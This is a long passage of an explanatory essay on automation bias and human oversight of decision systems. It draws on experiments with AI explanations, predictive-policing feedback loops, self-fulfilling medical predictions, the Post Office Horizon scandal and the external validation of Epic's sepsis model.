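The explanations did harm mainly because players paid too much attention to borrowers' competitiveness. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, players with explanations overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players without explanations. The AI's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so players who marked the borrower down for it were counting the same evidence twice.

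This experiment doesn't establish that players favoured explanations they already agreed with. The explanations gave competitiveness and patience the largest effects and agreeableness almost none, so players may simply have remembered what stood out.

The second experiment measured beliefs directly. In it, 153 German property experts estimated in euros how much an apartment's location, a balcony and the local share of Green voters added to its price per square metre. They then priced other apartments, and one group saw an AI's predictions and SHAP explanations while doing so. Afterwards all of them estimated the three contributions again. Bauer and colleagues treated each new belief as a weighted mixture of the old belief and the explanation. The explanation had a weight of 0.30 when it contradicted the expert about whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and 0.47 when it agreed. The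 weights were 0.15 and 0.45 for beliefs held with high confidence, and 0.34 and 0.45 for less confident beliefs, where the difference could be due to chance.

Bauer and colleagues attribute this pattern to confirmation bias, because someone who followed Bayes' rule would give every explanation the same weight. This holds only if she knows how good the explanations are. An expert who doesn't know has reason to doubt an AI that contradicts her, especially where she feels sure, so reasonable experts could produce the same pattern. Either way, explanations changed people's firmest beliefs the least, including any that were wrong.

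The experts also applied what they had learned from the explanations to a market where nobody had checked that it held. The explanations concerned apartments in Frankfurt and Cologne, where districts with many Green voters are more expensive. Bauer and colleagues then asked for the price of an apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern city with a very different market. For a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen explanations estimated €3,140 per square metre on average, while those who had worked without any AI estimated €4,752. The estimates of those who had seen explanations were not detectably more or less accurate overall.

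### Explanations that persuade

A convincing explanation might make people more likely to follow a system, whether it is right or wrong. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, both before and after they saw an AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right half the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations. On average, a participant switched from a right answer to a wrong one about once in the 12 tasks, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times.

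Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations can encourage such harmful switches. Participants who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. But among participants with similar views on competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful switches.

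Only the explanations were randomly assigned, and their overall effect was small. The correlation between seeing explanations and making harmful switches was 0.105, which could be due to chance with 200 people. Participants reported their attitudes after the tasks, so some may have called the AI competent because they had already followed it. The experiment is weak evidence that these explanations misled people, though it suggests how explanations might do so.

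Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals on global health. Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, or with the recommendation and a written rationale. These rationales differ from LIME's output because GPT-4 writes them the same way it writes its recommendations. They are plausible arguments that may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

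Screeners who had GPT-4's help, with or without rationales, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a proposal than screeners who had no AI help. The rationales made no detectable difference on objective criteria. But when GPT-4 failed a proposal on subjective criteria, screeners who saw rationales followed it 12 percentage points more often than those who got its help without them, and experts did so as much as anyone else. Screeners who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failure also overruled it more often. Reading the reasons closely may have led them to object, but screeners who already disagreed would also have had more reason to click.

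Subjective criteria have no agreed right answer, so following the AI more often is not necessarily a mistake. A later analysis compared the screeners' decisions with those of four experts. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a summary by the consultancy Okoone, reports that recommendations alone brought screeners closer to the experts, but adding rationales removed the gain. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports that screeners given rationales rejected more proposals that the experts would have advanced. Both accounts are second-hand, and four experts can be wrong about a new idea. But if the accounts are accurate, the rationales made screeners more willing to accept the AI's mistaken rejections.

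### Telling users how accurate the system is

A simpler aid is to state how often the system is right. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this with transcripts from a 1950s television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants read five transcripts and tried to pick the honest contestant in each. They then saw an AI's picks and could keep their own or switch. Depending on the group, the AI was right on 20%, 40% or 60% of the transcripts, and only some participants were told its accuracy.

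When participants did not know the worst AI's accuracy, using it lowered their success rate significantly below what they had achieved alone. When they knew, they relied on it less and the drop disappeared. Disclosing accuracy made little difference with the best AI, which improved results either way. The researchers found that people expected an AI to be good at this task, so the accuracy figure mattered only when it was lower than they expected. This fits Lu and Yin's finding that past agreement had no detectable overall effect on reliance once workers knew a model's accuracy.

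Of all these aids, a stated accuracy has the clearest benefit for the time it takes, since users can read it in a moment. But the participants received a figure that was exactly right for the transcripts in front of them. A hospital usually has a figure from other patients, perhaps in another country, and the system may perform much worse for some groups than that figure suggests. The value of disclosure therefore depends on how well the system was validated. An overall figure also doesn't tell the user which outputs are wrong. Participants with the worst AI only got back to the level they reached without AI. In principle they could have done better by avoiding its picks, because it was right 20% of the time, less often than a random guess among three contestants.

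### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means changing a procedure so that people must think about a problem before accepting an answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient swap to reduce the carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait for it to appear, or saw it only if they asked.

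Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an organisation that lets its staff choose their own tools may end up with those that are least effective at reducing it.

Their main comparison pooled the different designs, so it is not strong evidence for recording one's own judgement first, which many writers recommend. Matschak and colleagues suggest it as a safeguard, but all their participants answered before seeing the AI and still gave up correct answers, as did participants in the lie-detection experiment. Recording a first answer may still reduce such errors by making users more likely to defend it, but confirmation bias may also lead them to defend a wrong answer. Either way, the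 record lets an organisation see how often its staff changed right answers to wrong ones, which is useful wherever staff can judge a case before seeing the AI's output, as in cancer screening.

### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed that systems stop recommending answers and instead show the evidence for and against a hypothesis the user picks. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) was an early test of this idea. Participants who worked this way had an average overreliance score of 53, compared with 74 for those who received recommendations, and they took no longer. But a group that saw explanations without a recommendation scored 54, so the improvement may have come from removing the recommendation rather than from showing evidence on both sides. Participants who received recommendations were the least likely to miss out on good advice.

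Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared the two approaches using signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how much evidence she demands before saying yes. Let H be the hit rate (the share of true cases she accepts) and F the false-alarm rate (the share of false cases she accepts). Z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

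sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower threshold, c, means a doctor says yes on weaker evidence. Suppose she looks for pneumonia on 200 X-rays, 100 of which show it, and has a d′ of 2. The table shows what happens if her threshold falls by 0.34.

| | c = 0 | c = −0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia she identifies | 84 | 91 |
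| Healthy patients she wrongly treats | 16 | 25 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 168 | 166 |

Her accuracy hardly changes, but she wrongly treats half as many patients again. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would miss this.

Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. One group worked alone, and the others got an AI recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools to explore alternatives, or the tools without a recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time.

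Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. All three groups with recommendations had lower thresholds than the group working alone, by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, 0.34 with an added explanation and 0.21 with the tools. The group with only the tools had a threshold 0.09 lower than the group working alone, which could be due to chance. This group spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group with plain recommendations.

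A lower threshold isn't always worse, though Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. People working alone set a high threshold, so they missed real themes more often than they saw false ones, and recommendations brought the two errors closer to balance. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each error does. A lower threshold would be bad for an analyst deciding whom to accuse, but perhaps good for a doctor deciding whom to X-ray. The evidence for the tools is also modest, because their effect on the threshold differed from that of a plain recommendation by only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of about 0.06. Benk and Miller say that experts are just as susceptible, but their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of the task.

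### Considering the opposite

People can also look for opposing evidence without help from a system. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston showed students with strong views on the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students who got no special instructions rated the study that supported their side as better, and became surer of their views after reading both. Asking students to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no detectable difference. But the bias disappeared when the researchers told students to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if its results had supported the other side.

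The second instruction presumably worked because it gave students something specific to do. A doctor using a program could similarly ask, "If this score had been low, would I have trusted it or ordered an X-ray?" The question takes little time and applies to the cases where she and the program agree. However, no system advised the students, so the experiment is evidence that the instruction reduces confirmation bias but doesn't show whether it reduces automation bias. If a doctor has no opinion of her own, and so no opposite to consider, it might help to have a language model write reasons both for and against a proposal. Okoone reports that the researchers on the screening experiment suggest this but have not yet tested it.

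### Planted test cases

People miss more targets when targets are rare, as weapons are in airport baggage. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work by Wolfe's group traced this mostly to people demanding more evidence before reporting a target, though they could still tell targets from other objects.

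Airports use threat image projection to help screeners catch rare targets. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then gives the screener feedback on whether she caught it. This makes targets less rare and lets her employer measure how many she misses. Wolfe and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people keep a suitable threshold for reporting a target through later periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

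Even a clinic without ground truth for its daily work could adapt the method by mixing in old cases with a known diagnosis and a deliberately wrong output. None of Wolfe's experiments involved advice from a system, so we don't know how much this would improve oversight, but it would at least let the clinic measure oversight. A precise measurement would take time because it needs many cases. If a radiologist catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%.

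The planted errors also have to resemble the system's real mistakes, or staff will learn to catch only the obvious ones. Each planted error takes time that could go to a patient, and someone has to remove it before it reaches a real record. Frequent planted errors may also make a good system look worse than it is. Staff would then reject more correct outputs, so the clinic should also plant correct outputs on cases with known answers and count how many staff reject.

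### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their outputs and override them. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

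These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The most direct evidence on awareness comes from the researchers who ran the early cockpit experiments. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Bonnie Rosenblatt taught some participants about automation bias and the errors it causes. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person crews did no better than individuals. This result is relevant to another part of Article 14, which generally requires two people to confirm a remote identification based on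 faces or other physical features before anyone acts on it.

Those participants also had reliable gauges to check. The physicians in Pakistan had no such gauges, and planted errors lowered their scores even though they had taken a course on evaluating AI output. Knowing about automation bias can prompt an overseer to question an output, but it doesn't give her a way to tell whether the output is wrong, and it does little for a patient the system never flagged. A hospital could therefore train every overseer about automation bias and still not know how many of the system's errors they catch, and Article 14 does not expressly require anyone to measure this.

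## How can an organisation go on trusting a system that is wrong?

A bad system can build up what looks like a good record because acting on its outputs can determine which outcomes the organisation sees, change those outcomes, or influence the staff who judge them. Any of these effects can hide errors that no single doctor or official could notice, but that an organisation ought to find after collecting thousands of outcomes over years of use.

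### Looking where the system points

Suppose a benefits agency can audit 1,000 claims a year across two districts, and 5% of the claims in each district are fraudulent. A computer system rates the north as high-risk, so the agency sends 900 audits there and 100 to the south. The auditors find 45 frauds in the north and five in the south. The agency can truthfully report that 90% of the fraud it uncovered was in the district the system rated as high-risk.

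This is not evidence that the north has more fraud. If the system had sent 900 audits to the south instead, 90% of the detected fraud would have been there. The comparison would have favoured the system either way, just as Roxanne's checks favoured her gas gauge.

An analyst who divides frauds by audits will find a rate of 5% in both districts. But those rates are reliable only if the auditors picked claims at random within each district, and in practice the system often chooses the individual claims too. Suppose fraud in the south takes a form the system doesn't recognise, so the 100 audits there find only one case. The analyst now gets rates of 5% and 1%, and the system looks right again. The audit results are selective labels, like a bank's repayment records.

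The agency can expose the error by auditing some claims at random. Suppose it uses 200 of its 1,000 audits for randomly chosen claims, 100 from each district. If the north really had nine times as much fraud as the south (say 9% and 1%), these audits would find about nine frauds in the north and one in the south. Because the true rates are equal, they will find about five in each. One year's results could be misleading by chance, but two or three years' results together would probably settle the question. The agency loses nothing by auditing at random here, since the random audits find at least as much fraud as the targeted ones. If the system really were good at finding fraud, the random audits would find less, and the agency would have to accept that loss to know that the system is good.

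Without random audits, the error can last indefinitely. If the agency divides next year's audits in proportion to the frauds it found this year, it will again send 900 to the north and 100 to the south. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models what happens when police repeatedly use past records to decide where to patrol. The model has one officer, two areas, and an urn of balls, red for crimes recorded in one area and black for crimes recorded in the other. Every day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and the officer goes to the area of that colour. If she discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

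When the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with r red balls and b black ones, the final share follows a Beta(r, b) distribution, which depends only on the starting counts. If it starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with nine red balls and one black one, the final share averages 90%. The officer cannot learn from her records that the areas have the same crime rate, however long she patrols.

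If the rates differ slightly, the result is more extreme. With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends nearly all her time in the area with 11%, because its records grow a little faster and every extra record brings more visits. Ensign and colleagues count this as a failure because they want patrols in proportion to crime, which would mean about 48% and 52% of her time. A police chief who wanted only to discover as many crimes as possible might accept it, but she would be wrong to conclude from her records that the area the officer rarely visits has hardly any crime.

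Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated this problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016), which modelled what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used a commercial program called PredPol to look for drug crime. The program repeatedly sent police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions diverged from the pattern of drug use that Lum and Isaac had estimated from health surveys. Ensign and colleagues reused the Oakland data in their urn model, comparing the two areas with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379). A split in line with drug use would have sent about 57% of patrols to the first area, but the model ended up sending all of them there. Because residents' crime reports do not depend on where police go, adding them reduced the error, but it did not remove it.

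Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers discover, with a larger share discarded where officers go more often. If police spend 90% of their time in one area, they drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those discovered elsewhere. Applied to the benefits agency, this would leave 4.5 frauds in each district. In the simulations, the remedy brought the split of patrols close to the true split of crime. It assumes that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if they don't. For example, if officers stop people in one area for behaviour they ignore in the other, the corrected records will still contain that bias.

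There is less evidence from real policing. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues (2018) compared days when Los Angeles police patrolled according to an algorithm's predictions with days when they followed an analyst's, and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. Two of these researchers had helped to found PredPol. The result is somewhat reassuring about whom the police arrested, but the trial did not test whether police records drift away from true crime rates over several years.

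### Predictions that bring about their own outcome

Acting on a medical prediction can change what happens to the patient, whereas auditing a claim doesn't change whether it was fraudulent. Suppose a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain cancer. Of 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive for a year, and of 100 with slow-growing tumours, 70 do. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours do worse. Doctors then decide to spare those patients radiotherapy, which is gruelling and seems unlikely to save them. But the treatment was helping them, and without it only 20 in 100 survive for a year, instead of 50.

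The hospital checks how well the model separates survivors from patients who died. It pairs every survivor with every patient who died and counts how often the model gave the survivor the better outlook, with ties counting as half.

| | Survivors, fast-growing tumours | Survivors, slow-growing tumours | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model, everyone treated | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 60% |
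| After the model, only slow-growing tumours treated | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 75% |

Thirty more patients have died, and the model's score has gone up. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) analyses this kind of case and shows mathematically that a model can harm patients and still discriminate well between good and bad outcomes after doctors start using it.

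Checking calibration instead, by comparing predicted with actual survival rates, would reveal that something had changed. The model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. But the hospital might conclude that the model had been too optimistic, and retrain it on the new records. The new model would predict 20% survival for these patients, doctors would go on withholding treatment, and 20% would survive. It would now pass both checks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patients' outcomes, and so has been useless for decisions.

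Doctors know this problem from caring for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If a test suggests that a patient will not recover, doctors may withdraw life support, and her death then counts as a correct prediction. The American Heart Association called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in a 2019 statement on how to study such tests. A partial remedy is to study them in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support, since some patients with a bad result then have time to recover. For the same reason, the hospital in the example needs to know how patients with fast-growing tumours fare when doctors treat them, but it stopped collecting that information when it started following the model.

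### When users and systems learn from each other

Staff can also come to share a system's mistakes. Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested this in *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In one experiment, a first group judged whether sets of 12 faces were on average more happy or more sad. Half of the sets were more sad, but the group called about 53% of them sad. Glickman and Sharot trained an image-recognition model on those answers, and it classified about 65% of the sets as sad. New participants, who had no such tendency at first, then did the task with the model. They gave their own answer before seeing the model's each time, yet by the end they were calling about 56% of the sets sad.

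The model exaggerated the bias because following a slight tendency in uncertain answers helps a program predict them. If people call an ambiguous set of faces sad 53% of the time, a program that always gives the more likely answer will call every such set sad.

Biases grew more this way than when people learned from other people, and Glickman and Sharot report that participants often did not realise how much the AI had influenced them. According to The Debrief, participants were less swayed when the researchers told them that the AI's answers came from a person, and working with an accurate AI improved their judgement. People seem to learn from a system they expect to be good, which helps them when it is good. The change in the faces experiment was only about six percentage points, on a task where the answers were hard to see. The bias also passed only once from people to a model to other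 people, so we don't know how far it would grow if the cycle continued.

An organisation can unintentionally train a system and its users to agree with each other. Suppose a clinic retrains its diagnostic program every year on its doctors' latest diagnoses, while the doctors pick up the program's habits. The doctors and the program will agree more and more often. A manager who measures quality by their rate of agreement will think it is steadily improving, even if both are getting worse at recognising pneumonia.

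### Horizon and the missing money

The British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system for well over a decade. It began installing the system, Fujitsu's Horizon, in 1999. Horizon recorded the transactions at branches run by self-employed sub-postmasters and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the branch had a shortfall.

A sub-postmaster could count her cash and print a list of her branch's transactions, but she could not check the figure the cash was supposed to match. Fujitsu kept the log of known faults and the full audit records. About 550 sub-postmasters took the Post Office to the High Court, where Mr Justice Fraser ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's faults could create false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and that the version in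 use until 2010 was not remotely robust.

One of these faults came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. The sub-postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch when the screen seemed to freeze. She pressed the key several more times, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu searched its records and found more than 100 similar events over five years, though the Post Office had corrected most of them.

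The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for shortfalls and demanded that they pay. For years Horizon gave them no way to mark a figure as disputed, and they had to sign off the accounts before the branch could continue trading. Some signed accounts they knew did not match their cash, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having this trouble.

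Theft and software faults can both cause a shortfall, so a shortfall alone cannot show that someone stole, though investigators often read it that way. The Post Office argued in court that Horizon was robust and that its faults rarely had a lasting effect on a branch's accounts. Even if that had been true, a shortfall would not have been enough to show theft, because theft is rare too. Suppose that in one year ten of 10,000 branches have a large shortfall because of theft, and another ten because of a fault. Horizon's accounts would be correct for 99.9% of branches, yet half of the people with large shortfalls would be innocent.

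Other evidence, such as the fault log or signs that the sub-postmaster had spent the money, could have distinguished between the two explanations. The Post Office's own investigator reported finding no evidence of theft by Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. The Post Office charged her with theft anyway, and dropped the charge when she pleaded guilty to false accounting and agreed to repay the money.

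Many others paid without going to court. The law firm Freeths, in *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), argues that the Post Office took in millions of pounds this way and noted the profit instead of asking why the figures did not add up. Each payment also balanced the books, so the Post Office had less reason to check whether any money had been missing.

### How each conviction supported the next

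The Post Office was the supposed victim of these crimes, and it also investigated them and brought most of the prosecutions. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, challenged Horizon at her trial in 2010. Shortly before it began, Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed a fault that had affected dozens of branches, and a note of their meeting recorded the risk that revealing it could affect court cases about Horizon. Her lawyers did not receive the note. The jury convicted her of theft and she went to prison while pregnant. A Post Office lawyer then wrote to colleagues that he hoped the case would deter other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon".

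In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra. It described a wider pattern in which the Post Office treated a shortfall on an unreliable system as a certain loss and left defendants to prove otherwise, while withholding the material they needed. Each conviction then seemed to confirm that Horizon was reliable.

Anyone who counted each of the hundreds of convictions as separate evidence that Horizon was reliable was making the error called correlation neglect. The convictions looked independent because they involved different people, courts and juries, but in many of them the essential evidence came from Horizon. Guilty pleas were little better as evidence, since some defendants pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison.

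Misplaced trust explains only part of this. In July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the statutory inquiry, published the first volume of its report. He found that a number of Post Office employees, some senior, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate. Confirmation bias may have misled an investigator who believed the helpline's reassurances, but it doesn't explain why anyone who knew about the faults kept quiet.

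### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred English criminal courts from admitting computer records unless the party relying on them could show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section in 1997, as the Post Office wanted, according to the Law Gazette. The commission accepted the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by incorrect data entry, but many errors in the Post Office's Horizon system were neither.

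After the repeal, as Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty*, an older common-law presumption returned, and the defendant again had to show that a computer had not worked correctly. Strictly speaking, the defendant needed only to produce some evidence of a malfunction, and the prosecution, which still had to prove guilt, would then have had to prove that the computer was reliable. But people without access to the system can seldom obtain such evidence, as Computer Weekly points out in *The Data Bill*, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes that sub-postmasters also lacked the computing and accounting skills to locate a fault.

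A group of experts led by the barrister Paul Marshall warned the government in 2020 that the presumption rests on a false choice between a computer that works and one that doesn't. The Law Gazette quotes them as saying that this choice would seem "wholly unreal" to anyone with expertise. A large program can process a million sales correctly and then record the next one four times.

But keeping section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters. Fujitsu employees signed statements for prosecutions saying that Horizon had been operating properly, and a court might have accepted those as proof. The Post Office also failed in its separate duty to disclose evidence that helped the defence. A rule requiring prosecutors to hand over fault logs and records of software changes, as Marshall's group recommended, would have dealt more directly with what went wrong.

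Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), and in September 2026 its page still listed the call for views only as closed. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and required courts to be satisfied that disputed computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew it after talks with the minister. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Lord Arbuthnot had the impression the government would change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead, and that he complained this left the presumption in place.

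The government worries that making prosecutors prove that every device worked would slow down cases, including those about fraud and sexual offences, which often depend on digital evidence. Lord Arbuthnot replied that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function. Chakrabarti's amendment would have admitted unchallenged evidence without further proof, so prosecutors would have had extra work mainly in disputed cases.

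### The inquiry and redress in late 2026

Williams said in July that his final report was some months away, and he had still not published it in late November 2026. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that detectives had interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution. They hoped to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028, if they got enough staff.

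In 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon redress schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people and settled 87% of claims, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for people with overturned convictions closes to new claims on 31 July 2027. The government has also ordered an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon.

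### What carries over to learned models

Horizon was conventional software that made no predictions and learned nothing from data. Its false shortfalls came from mistakes in how people had written or run it, and an engineer with the full records could often trace one to its cause. A learned model gives some wrong answers even when it works as its makers intended, so proof that it was "operating properly" would not show whether a particular answer was right. A court would need to know how often the model is wrong in cases like the defendant's. Probable Futures, a group of academics, told the Ministry of Justice in 2025 that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for systems of this kind.

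The Post Office's other failures could happen with any system. It controlled the evidence that could have proved Horizon wrong, and it treated the people who reported errors as suspects. It also took repayments and convictions as evidence that Horizon was right, although both resulted from Horizon's figures. A learned model could repeat this mistake in its predictions. If the Post Office had trained a fraud detector on its convictions, the detector would have rated sub-postmasters with unexplained shortfalls as likely thieves. The Post Office would have prosecuted more of them, and the new convictions would have made the detector look accurate.

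## How does medicine test models that clinicians cannot see into?

Outsiders can check a medical model more easily than they could check Horizon, because hospitals record the model's outputs and what later happened to the patients. Researchers check models in stages, and each stage can reveal errors that the others miss.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validation: developers test the model on patients they held back from their own data | Patterns that arose by chance in the data used to build it | A poor definition of the disease, or worse performance elsewhere |
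| External validation: researchers test it on patients from other places or times | Worse performance on different patients | Faults in a hospital's live data, and how staff respond |
| Silent trial: the model runs on current patients, but staff do not see its outputs | Faulty live data, and how many alerts to expect | How staff respond |
| Trial in use: staff use the model for some patients and work without it for others | Ignored alerts, automation bias and harm to patients | Problems that appear after the trial |
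| Monitoring: the hospital keeps checking after it adopts the model | Changes in patients, software or staff habits | Errors that the model's own influence hides |

### Measuring accuracy

In 2018 the American company Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognise as it develops. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a set threshold. It uses a fairly simple type of formula, so it is opaque to clinicians mainly because the company keeps the formula secret.

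In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using an alert threshold of 6. The table shows the results, with some counts calculated by subtraction.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
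| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, here 843 of 2,552, or 33%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom the model does not flag, here 83%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 843 of 6,971, or 12%. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of a model when the disease is rare. This model classified 80% of these stays correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified 93% correctly.

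The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. If sepsis had been half as common at Michigan, and the sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, only about 6% of alerts would have been correct.

All these figures change with the threshold. To measure *discrimination*, how well a model separates patients with the disease from those without it, researchers use the pair-counting method from the radiotherapy example. The share of pairs the model ranks correctly is its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect model. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63.

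*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. A model that reported twice each patient's true risk would still rank patients correctly, so its AUC would be unaffected, but a doctor who took its percentages literally would overtreat. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's model had poor discrimination and poor calibration.

### Why the developer's figures were better

Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. It had built and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, so a shortage of data was not the problem.

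In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave two reasons for the gap in accuracy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also treated the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, as the onset of sepsis. "In essence, they developed the model to predict sepsis that was recognized by clinicians", he said.

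The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the patient's score. The model would then seem to confirm her suspicion. Internal validation could not reveal this, because the patients Epic held back had the same kinds of records as the rest. Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened.

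They also checked how much the alerts could have added to what doctors were already doing. Of the 843 patients the model correctly flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics in good time. That is one such patient for every 38 patients with an alert.

Epic replied that hospitals could choose a higher threshold to reduce false alarms for doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the model was already missing two-thirds of patients with sepsis, and a higher threshold would have made it miss even more without changing the AUC. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, but said the two sides disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it starts, and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to patients.

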